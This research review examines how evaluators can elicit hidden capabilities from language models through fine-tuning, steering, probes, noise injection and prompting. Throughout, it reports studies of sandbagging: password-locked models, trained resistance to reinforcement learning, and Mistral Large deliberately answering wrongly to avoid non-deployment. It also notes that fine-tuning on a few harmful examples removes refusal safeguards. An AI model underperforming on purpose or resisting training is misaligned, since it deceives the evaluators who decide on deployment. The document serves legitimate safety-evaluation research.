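In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies tasks and a grader, usually a program, that scores the model's own attempts.

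### Four grades of access

| Access | What an evaluator can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public service with data filters | Whether permitted training data raise the score | The provider may reject demonstrations of the dangerous task |
| The same service, unfiltered | Whether demonstrations of the dangerous task bring out the skill | Someone has to produce good demonstrations |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning against a grader | Whether the model can find good answers that nobody demonstrated | The model has to succeed now and then |
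| Free choice of loss function, with the weights in hand | All of these, and how small a change to the model is enough | The work takes skill and computing power |

Filters on public services block many of the tests safety evaluators want to run. On Microsoft's service, a training job fails if the data contain harmful content above a set severity, and Microsoft tests the trained model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. An evaluator could instead train the model on harmless material, such as ordinary laboratory protocols, and see whether its score on dangerous questions rises. If it doesn't, the model may lack the skill, or the permitted data may have been unsuitable. This is why Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning among their grey-box methods.

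Even the first grade of access is becoming hard to get as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service. Since July 2026, only organizations that have recently used a fine-tuned model can train new ones, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only o4-mini, which OpenAI planned to shut down in October, so the reinforcement service may already have no model to train. Microsoft's *reinforcement fine tuning* page also lists GPT-5, but only in a private preview.

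An evaluator who has the weights, or equivalent remote access, can write the loss function and choose which weights to train. For example, the evaluator can reward correct answers while penalizing any other change in the model's behavior. This control helps to distinguish a skill the model already had from one it learned during training.

### Models with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on using fine-tuning to elicit hidden skills, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when prompted, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the skill itself, so it could ask a model to translate French words like a professional but couldn't include a French dictionary.

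Greenblatt and colleagues wanted models whose hidden skills they could verify, so they trained models with about seven billion weights to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks included programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

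On tasks that required long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the model's lost performance. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than using four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorize.

Training on one subject also unlocked others. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a single model on both programming and mathematics, then trained it on 512 demonstrations from only one of them. Its performance usually recovered about as well as if the demonstrations had covered both. This worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker before the training.

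Poor demonstrations were much less effective. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often remained far below what they could do with the password, and adding more demonstrations didn't bring them up to that level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3's dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those scores may have been too low for the same reason.

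A prompt without the password would have shown only the weak model's performance. An evaluator who can't fine-tune therefore can't conclude from a failed prompt that the model lacks the skill. They also can't conclude that the skill is hard to reach, because one good example might be enough to bring it out.

These locks were artificial, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that naturally hidden skills may be harder to recover. Their models had recently been trained on the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. In a toy experiment on models with 18 million weights, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later, though they did eventually unlock.

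### What later experiments found

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested several elicitation methods on password-locked models and found fine-tuning generally the most effective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, a contest run by UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests. Another team had to find those two, and it had 80 person-hours for the stage in which it could use fine-tuning.

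Training on one correct demonstration of a test restored full performance on it in both underperforming models. Training on a different test, which had worked well in 2024, helped only one of them. The model it helped, Cedar, held back on many tests, and training it on a single science question raised its score on hacking challenges by 17 points. The other, Oak, held back only on the hacking challenges, and training it on other tests did not raise its score there. The searching team hadn't had time to set up training for tasks that involve tools, so it wrongly cleared Oak.

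A model that hides one dangerous skill may therefore reveal it only when trained on that skill. This is a strong argument for unfiltered access, since a public fine-tuning service is most likely to reject demonstrations of such a skill. For the same reason, a week of fine-tuning access may not be enough if the dangerous task is complicated to set up.

### Teaching or eliciting

The same contest shows how easily training can teach a skill. In the tic-tac-toe test, training on a single demonstration brought most of the models close to a perfect score, including ones that had never held back. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have thought all these models had been hiding their ability.

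Oak's result is also ambiguous, though less obviously. Training on one demonstration raised its score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, whereas the password raised it by 13. Removing the lock can't alone explain the other 22 points or so. Either Oak learned something from the demonstration, or the training elicited ability that the password did not.

The training method alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning elicited a capability or created it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behavior it wouldn't have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify behavior it already had. Evaluators therefore need controls, and there are three main ones.

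If a handful of examples produces a large and general improvement, the model probably had most of the skill already. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that controlled experiments traced the difference to what the model already knew. An evaluator with access to the weights can also limit how many of them training changes. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, still a tiny fraction of the billions in a typical model.

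This control is not enough on its own, because a model can learn some simple tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, from one example. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the expected answer format, and Donoway and colleagues note that this produces a quick early gain unrelated to the skill being tested. Evaluators can avoid confusing the two by making sure the model uses the right format before fine-tuning starts.

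**Unrelated training data.** If training on history questions raises a chemistry score, the questions can't have taught the model chemistry. But an unchanged score doesn't show that a model lacks a skill, as Oak's hacking result illustrates. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a dilemma in choosing the training data. The more the data resemble the test, the more likely they are to teach the skill, but if they differ too much, a model could do well on them and still underperform on the test.

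Fine-tuning can raise a model's score even when the training data is useless. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on a few of the weak model's own answers, performance rose on two of the four tasks. The increase was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, but an evaluator needs to measure it before attributing the whole improvement to the demonstrations.

To check whether fine-tuning taught the suspect model a skill or revealed one it already had, an evaluator can give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If, hypothetically, the comparison model gains 10 points and the suspect model gains 40, teaching probably doesn't explain most of the difference. In the contest, the searching team fine-tuned a smaller model that it knew wasn't holding back, and one demonstration raised its score on a set of reasoning questions by 10 points. A programming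 demonstration raised that score by the same amount, so even an honest model may perform below its best until someone fine-tunes it. Another honest model gained 10 points on science questions, and the team wrongly continued to suspect it.

A good comparison model is hard to find. It should lack the skill in question but learn about as quickly as the suspect model, and a smaller model may learn more slowly. An earlier snapshot of the suspect model, or a version trained without the relevant documents, would be better, but only the developer can provide one.

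### Limiting how far training can go

An evaluator who can write the loss function can also build the limit into the training. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the evaluator subtracts a penalty of $\beta$ times the distance between the new model's probabilities and the original model's (measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If $p$ is the original chance of a right answer, the chance $p'$ that best balances reward and penalty satisfies

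$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, training can multiply the odds of a right answer by about 22,000. A success rate of 0.1% would rise to 96%, but a rate of one in a billion would rise only to about 0.002%. By choosing $\beta$, the evaluator in effect decides in advance how rare a skill can be and still count as hidden.

This result is idealized. A real model won't follow the formula exactly because training changes weights that many tasks share, and the model can't learn from right answers it never produces. The choice of $\beta$ is also a judgment, like the cap on an attacker's budget in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, but publishing $\beta$ would let others see how much change the evaluator allowed.

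### When no one can write the demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning works best when someone can do the task well. If a model is better than the people who write its demonstrations, training it to imitate them may hide its real ability, as training the locked models to imitate Llama 7B did. This is already a problem in some subjects, since gpt-oss outscored human experts on one biology test after OpenAI trained it. Experts can compensate for a while by taking more time, such as a week to demonstrate a task that a model does in five minutes.

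A model may also work best in ways that people wouldn't think to demonstrate. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. Training the agents to work like people could make them worse at these tasks.

Reinforcement fine-tuning does not need demonstrations, as long as someone can recognize a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues used a simple version of it on their locked models. In each of 50 rounds, a model attempted 640 problems and then trained on its 64 best attempts. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and code criticism. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it almost never answered correctly.

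The reason is clear from the way a common method, GRPO, learns. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training pushes it towards or away from attempt $i$ according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a value of about 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 10%, 57% of groups contain both successes and failures. At 0.1%, fewer than 1% do. OpenAI's guide likewise tells customers that a model with a 0% success rate can't improve this way. A few mediocre demonstrations can help here, because they may produce the first successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

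A model could exploit this weakness by avoiding good answers during training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Exploration Hacking*. One model tried to answer biology questions incorrectly, and reinforcement learning raised its score from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to over 50%. Another always chose the shortest option, and its score didn't change. Its attempts at any one question were nearly all the same, so there were almost no differences between them for training to use.

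In a programming experiment by Jang and colleagues, a model passed about 65% of the tests normally but only 20% when the task mentioned software that UK AISI uses for safety evaluations. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the lost performance. Supervised fine-tuning recovered it within about 100 training steps, using a smaller model's solutions that had been filtered for quality. Demonstrations from a weaker model can therefore be enough if someone can identify the good ones, but no good demonstrations would be available for a task that only the suspect model can do.

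Jang and colleagues trained their models to resist reinforcement learning, and a monitor that read only the models' answers could detect the resistance. They also found that leading models sometimes reason about holding back in this way when they have enough information about their training. Resistance to reinforcement learning is therefore possible, but it is not yet an established explanation for any real model's low score.

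Redwood Research suggests countering it by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that the model does. People have to think of the strategy first, which becomes harder as models surpass their evaluators.

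## What activations and gradients add

An evaluator can fine-tune a model without seeing its internals, but access to activations and gradients allows more targeted methods. Some of these improve the model's performance and so raise the measured score. Others only suggest that the model is hiding a skill, and the score doesn't change until someone finds a way to elicit that skill.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | What comes out | Score or signal |
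|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided prompt search | Gradients, and questions with known answers | Text to add to a prompt | Can raise the score |
| Soft prompt | The same, and a way to feed vectors into the model | A few trained input vectors | Can raise the score |
| Steering | A way to read and change activations | Answers from the altered model | Can raise the score |
| Probe | Activations with labels | A number for each answer | Signal only |
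| Weight noise | A way to disturb the weights, and a scored test | Scores at each noise level | Signal, and sometimes a higher score |

### Searching for inputs

Suppose an evaluator wants to add 20 tokens to a question to make the right answer more likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change just one of the 20. Someone limited to queries has to try them one by one, but gradients can rank them all at once. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, $e$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, swapping the token there changes the loss by roughly

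$$(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot g.$$

The evaluator runs the model on the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The resulting prompt is often gibberish, but anyone with a chat window could type it. Unlike fine-tuning, this method can therefore show what users could achieve by typing.

The search could find a string that pushes the model towards the answer to one particular question. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, guarded against this by searching for a single string that worked on every question, since one string can't contain all the answers. They did the same when they disturbed embeddings and activations directly.

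A soft prompt is a few extra vectors that the evaluator puts in front of the question and trains with gradients, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The vectors don't have to correspond to real tokens. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes measuring how far a model is from a capability by the number of vectors needed to reach a given performance, so a model that needs two is closer than one that needs 50. But as with fine-tuning, the training may teach the model something as well as reveal what it can already do, because ten vectors in a model of width 4,096 contain 40,960 trainable numbers.

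### Steering, and why it often fails

To steer a model, the evaluator adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at some layer while the model runs:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + a\,v$$

The number $a$ sets the strength. Evaluators usually find $v$ by running the model on contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one asking for honest answers and one asking for false ones, and subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. They can also train $v$ with gradients. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors trained this way at any of many layers recovered a substantial part of the reasoning improvement from full fine-tuning.

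Steering depends on the rest of the network responding to the vector. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction associated with backtracking, where a model goes back over its own reasoning. Adding it made a reasoning model backtrack but had no such effect on the base model, even when the direction came from the base model's own activations.

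Hofstätter and colleagues had concluded from their password-locked models that steering was a poor way to bring out hidden skills. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that the operation was at fault. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they set the activation's position along $v$ to a target $t^*$, the position it has when the model answers honestly:

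$$h \;\rightarrow\; h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t^*v$$

In one small model, the position was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved the position upward, accuracy stayed low until about 61% of the way, at around 31, then rose steeply. Adding 40 to the locked value would reach only 12 and barely change accuracy. Setting the position to zero, another common technique, recovered only about a third of this model's hidden performance on average. An evaluator who tried either technique could easily conclude that the model had no hidden ability.

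The choice of layers matters too. In Llama-3-8B, changing five well-chosen layers recovered all of the hidden performance, while changing every layer in the range recovered 45% of it.

Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, Le and colleagues' method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores on multiple-choice science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction.

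These results depended on having the password, because the researchers found $t^*$ using activations recorded while the model was answering honestly. An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging doesn't have the password. Without it, recovery on a test of hazardous knowledge fell to about 28%. A direction taken from a different kind of sandbagging, in which a model was told to answer wrongly, recovered roughly nothing from a model with a trained lock.

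*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) instead switches off some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers recorded every head's output on 400 questions, under instructions to answer correctly and under incentives to answer wrongly, and grouped heads whose outputs varied together. They then switched off the heads that lost the most connections to their group when the model was underperforming. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping method, this recovered more performance than switching off random heads did on average, and it lowered accuracy under instructions to answer correctly by at most 1.25 points. But the models were underperforming because of incentives in their prompt, which an evaluator who writes the prompt can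 leave out.

### Probes and their false alarms

A probe uses the same kind of direction as steering, but only reads it. The evaluator collects activations with known labels, such as "honest" and "deceptive", and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$w\cdot h+b$$

is high for one group and low for the other. The evaluator then calculates this number for new answers and flags those above a threshold. However accurate the probe is, the model's answers don't change.

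Activation-based detection can still save a lot of work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another detector of this kind, which strongly flagged a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who saw only the model's answers would have had to read many of them to tell whether it was underperforming or lacked the ability.

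The contest to find the two underperforming models, Cedar and Oak, is a sobering test of probes. Before it could fine-tune anything, the searching team spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models, using transcripts, prompts and probes. It classified only one correctly. It gave each of the three harmless models a probability above 90% of sandbagging and declared that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. (The team probably exaggerated its confidence, since the rules rewarded extreme answers.)

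Taylor and colleagues trained probes on activations from true and false statements, after telling the model to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, whose scores were clearly raised across many tests, but the team, with some reason, didn't trust them enough to act on this. The opposing team had trained Baobab, a harmless model, to overuse double negatives and repeat the answer options, and both habits triggered the probe. Maple, another harmless model, looked suspicious only because the team had compared it with a small sample of ordinary chat. The probes didn't work at all on Oak.

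The team relied mostly on transcripts and prompts, which did worse than internals, so it would be unfair to blame internals for the result. Yew, one of the models the team suspected most, was a copy of the small model it had been given as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. After the contest, the researchers tried probes trained specifically on sandbagging, which would have been about as useful as the original probes. They also tried sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break activations into features with readable descriptions. These found suspicious features in Cedar and Oak, such as one for acknowledging possibly incorrect information. But the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model on the same tests concerned refusing an unethical request, which could have looked just as suspicious.

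False alarms are especially damaging when few models hold back. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model in 20 does, and that a probe flags 90% of the models that hold back and 20% of those that don't. About four in five of the flagged models would not be holding back.

A probe can also miss a model that holds back in an unfamiliar way. Le and colleagues fitted their steering direction on school science and used it as a detector. It separated sandbagging from honest answers almost perfectly on hazardous knowledge, but did slightly worse than guessing on a different kind of sandbagging.

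### Shaking the weights

Adding random noise to a model's weights normally makes it perform worse. Tice, Kreer and colleagues reasoned in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) that if a model is holding back a skill, noise might disrupt whatever suppresses the skill before it damages the skill itself. They raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, repeated this with five random seeds, and divided the best score by the score without noise.

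This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models doing their best, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models told to underperform. A simple classifier using only the ratio identified which models were sandbagging with 96.2% accuracy when tested on models left out of its training. The evaluator doesn't need to see the weights, because the developer could add the noise and return the scores.

Their most interesting case involved Mistral Large, which nobody had told to underperform. Its instructions asked for maximum performance, but it then read a developer's note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 66.6% of 30 school math problems, and in some of its reasoning it stated that it was giving wrong answers to stay below the threshold. Adding noise both signaled the hidden skill and recovered it, as two of the noisy versions solved all 30 problems and didn't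 mention the note. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would have only about a 0.3% chance of getting all 30 right even once in 500 attempts.

Later results are much less encouraging. When Taylor and colleagues added noise to the contest models, the average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was holding back and 1.038 where it performed well. That difference is too small and too inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. Le and colleagues found that noise recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap in their eleven locked models. Yet Tice and colleagues had also tested two password-locked models and got ratios of 3.1 and 5.0.

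Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. If a locked model scores 2% and its unlocked version 92% (again invented), noise that raises the score to 4% gives a ratio of 2 but recovers only about 2% of the gap. The ratio can therefore be a strong signal even when the score is nearly useless as an estimate of the capability. How the researchers trained each lock probably matters too. Mahran shows formally that noise exposes a hidden ability and then degrades it, but the result assumes that the concealment is the weakest part. Even then, the noisy model does no better than an unconcealed model with the same damage, so its score may still be too low.

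### When queries do as well or better

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* trained models to know something and deny knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and a third knew the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret, with or without help from tools.

Four of the tools used the model's internals. Adding noise to the activations was largely ineffective, and comparing activations with the embeddings of individual tokens sometimes pointed to both genders at once. Sparse autoencoders helped, as did the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to activations from a middle layer to show which words the model would predict from them. But prefilling the model's answer, or having it write the user's next message, worked better. These two methods succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded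 instructions and the user's gender, although almost nothing worked on direct questions about the secret word. Direct questions are a basic problem for the internal tools because a model can refuse to answer without recalling the secret, in which case the secret may not be in its activations.

In an earlier draft, the internal tools looked far better at finding the secret word because the researchers had trained the models on so little besides the secret that traces of it had spread through their activations. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. Internal tools may succeed on other artificially trained models for the same reason, so those results deserve some suspicion.

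A larger comparison had a similar result. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behavior.

| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
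| Chat plus automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat plus automated sampling of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat plus automated prefills | 51.6% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering made the agent worse because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to follow false leads. Some internal tools helped on the easier models, where the five averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they averaged three to four percentage points below chat alone.

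The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better investigator might get more from noisy tools. It also often failed to use the good tools it had. Much of the success of the three best query tools came from a second model that wrote varied prompts for the agent. Without it, the same techniques did no better than chat. These queries also require the evaluator to write raw text outside the normal chat format or to start the model's answer, which products don't usually allow. Sheshadri and colleagues tested for hidden behavior, so their percentages don't show how much of a hidden skill each tool would recover.

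In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) avoided artificial secrets by using Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and counted how many known facts appeared in the answers. Plain text completion, a prompt with 16 examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning on general honesty worked best. Steering towards honesty worked less well. In the smaller model, ten ordinary answers to each question contained 26% of the facts, and ten answers after honesty fine-tuning contained 73%. The fine-tuning data didn't cover the censored topics, so it couldn't have taught the model those facts.

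Queries also detected falsehoods well. The researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes did about as well on the smaller model and worse on the larger one, but they took less compute to run.

### What internals add once an evaluator can fine-tune

Access to activations and gradients has so far added very little for an evaluator who only wants a higher score. Le and colleagues matched fine-tuning but didn't beat it, and one demonstration brought out everything that Cedar and Oak were hiding. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its edits to activations require access to the weights, and that anyone with that access could already fine-tune the model. An evaluator who has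 to choose between fine-tuning and activation and gradient access should usually ask for fine-tuning.

Steering can help settle whether a higher score reflects a skill the model already had or a new one. Unlike the tic-tac-toe demonstration, which models could simply copy, Le and colleagues' edit writes the same few values into the activations whatever the question is, so it cannot supply the answers to a varied test. If the score still jumps, and random directions of the same size have no effect, the model almost certainly had the knowledge already.

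Steering may also reduce the need for dangerous demonstrations. Le and colleagues used a few honest examples from school science to recover about 90% of the hidden performance on hazardous knowledge. This would help where nobody can write good demonstrations or a developer won't allow them. It would probably not have worked on Oak, which answered science questions normally, so its science answers offered no contrast between honest and dishonest ones. Steering is also less reliable when the model has to write more than an option letter. On programming tasks, it recovered over 90% of the gap in three models specialized in code, but only 39% in a general model, and it also damaged that model's unlocked performance.

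Niyigaba and colleagues report that information about attention heads improved existing fine-tuning methods. Unlike a fine-tuning run, a probe can be applied to every answer in a test with little extra work. If its readings are higher on one group of tasks, an evaluator with only a week could fine-tune on those tasks first. False alarms are acceptable for this purpose because they waste some computing time but don't lead the evaluator to judge an honest model dishonest.

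Taylor and colleagues point out that detecting a sandbagging model is harder than removing the sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants the model's best score can fine-tune every model without knowing which ones were sandbagging. But a developer would want to know whether a model had been holding back deliberately, since that is alarming whatever the score. Fine-tuning was still the best detection method in the contest, although it produced false alarms.

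Some models resist both approaches. Le and colleagues tested a password-locked model with an added defense called circuit-breaking, which scrambles the activations whenever the password is missing. The model still had the skill, since the password restored it. Without the password, their edit recovered none of the gap and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On another group's version of such a model, the edit seemed to recover 89% when the researchers measured only the probabilities of the answer letters. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent and the edit actually recovered 35%.

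## How large the gap is on open-weight models

When a model's weights are public, outside researchers can measure how much a query-only test misses. They need a model whose true ability they already know. They can then test one level of access at a time to see how much of that ability it brings out.

The usual way to get such a model is to take one that does well on a test and train it to do badly. Let $B$ be its score before this training, $L$ its low score afterwards, and $E(a)$ the best score that a tester with access $a$ can then draw from it. The share recovered is

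$$R(a)=\frac{E(a)-L}{B-L}.$$

A share of 0 means the tester found nothing the model was hiding, and a share of 1 means the tester found all of it.

### Sixty-five versions of one model

Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights. It scored 0.70 on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Guessing scores 0.25. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each method and added one that another group had released, for a total of 65 versions.

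The researchers tried to recover the unlearned biology knowledge in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt. The other six perturbed the embeddings or a middle layer's activations, deleted the least important 15% of the weights, or fine-tuned the model in one of three ways. The table gives scores for the most successful version from each unlearning method, and its shares are calculated from the published scores.

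| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best prompt method | Best change to activations or weights | Share recovered by prompts | Share recovered by changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5% | 91% |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 30% | 102% |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 3% | 85% |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 18% | 70% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 18% | 84% |
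| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 2% | 88% |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 4% | 93% |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% | 19% |
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | – |

Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaking defense that also withstood some of the methods in the previous section, did best at removing biology knowledge while keeping the model useful. It lowered the model's biology score by 0.44. The best prompt method recovered 0.02 of that, about 5%, so an evaluator who could only write prompts would have reported that the model did barely better than guessing. The best change to the activations or weights recovered 0.40, about 91%.

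The GradDiff and TAR models could hardly write fluent text, so their scores are hard to interpret. Across the other six methods, prompts recovered 13% on average and changes to the activations or weights recovered 87%.

The small shares are imprecise because the published scores are rounded to two decimal places. A gain of 0.02 could be anything from 0.01 to 0.03, so the 5% could be anything from about 2% to 7%. The original score of 0.70 is also a lower bound on what the model knew, since a good prompt raised it to 0.75. With 0.75 as the starting point, the two shares for representation rerouting become 4% and 82%.

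The better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt method on 64 of the 65 versions. UK AISI then contributed its own prompt method, which most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the versions all come from one original model and eight recipes, which makes them closer to eight independent trials than to 65.

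### Was the contest fair?

Three of the prompt methods needed more access than a chat window gives. GCG and AutoPrompt used gradients to choose tokens, and BEAST used token probabilities. Only the handwritten prompt and the search in which another model proposed the wording could have worked through queries alone. A black-box tester limited to those two would have done no better than the results in the table's prompt column, and perhaps worse.

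Fine-tuning also did better with far less computation than the GCG prompt search, which took at least 5,120 passes through the model to build a prompt. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning took 16 training steps or fewer. Their appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps, but even those used far less computation than the prompt search. A white-box evaluator with little computing power would therefore have done well here.

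In other ways, the comparison put prompting at a disadvantage. Each method had to find a single string to use on every question, whereas a person could reword each question, follow up, or ask the model to reason first. Che and colleagues also generally reported averages for the gradient-guided methods, which may understate how well the best prompt worked. They tried prompts with many worked examples and prompts in other languages, but dropped both because they consistently failed.

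A better search can narrow the gap a lot. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments by Jakub Łucki and co-authors on Zephyr-7B, another small model. RMU had cut its WMDP-Bio score from 64.4% to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five harmless examples raised it to 62.4%, recovering 94% of the loss. An improved form of GCG reached 53.9%. If it started from the same 29.9%, it recovered about 70% of the loss, compared with the 18% that prompts recovered from Che and colleagues' RMU model. But this search needs gradients and compares the unlearned model's activations with the original's, and an outside evaluator would hardly ever have both models.

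### Where prompts did as well

On the original Llama model, the best prompt method scored 0.75, and the best method that changed the activations or weights scored 0.71. This model had no hidden capabilities, so fine-tuning had little to restore. Someone with the weights could type the same prompt, so the access gap here is zero rather than negative.

Good prompting also overcame refusals. Che and colleagues ran similar tests on nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt methods on all eight refusing models, but it did not generally beat Cascade, a private tool from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Much of the apparent gap for refusals therefore came from using weak, single-turn prompts.

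The task can matter as much as the method. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, found that prompting could bring out hidden skills on multiple-choice questions, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked. A multiple-choice answer takes one token, so a prompt may be enough to make the model choose the right one. A working program needs hundreds of good tokens in a row, and a model trained to write bad code may start doing so again at any of them.

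Casademunt and colleagues got mixed results on the two censored Qwen3 models they tested. In the model with eight billion weights, fine-tuning on general honesty brought out far more facts than any other method. In the one with 32 billion, it had no comparable lead over text completion and prompts with worked examples. Part of the difference may come from a quirk of the smaller model, which always reasons before it answers. This interferes with prefills and similar techniques.

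### Bigger models, but thinner comparisons

Several groups have tested larger models, though none has repeated Che and colleagues' comparison on one.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They multiplied each model's accuracy on a dangerous-knowledge test by the share of harmful requests it complied with, then measured how much this product rose after they removed the safeguards. For the Llama models, fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers was enough to remove the safeguards. The product rose more in larger models.

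Multiplying compliance by accuracy could produce this result even if larger models don't hide more. In an invented example, removing the safeguards raises compliance from 10% to 90% in two models, a small one with an accuracy of 0.4 and a large one with 0.8. The product rises by 0.32 for the small model and 0.64 for the large one, although the safeguards were equally weak and neither model's knowledge changed. Dombrowski and colleagues read accuracy from the probabilities of the answer letters, which gives a usable answer even when the model would have refused. So their result mostly measures how much danger refusals hold back, rather than the gap between prompting and fine-tuning.

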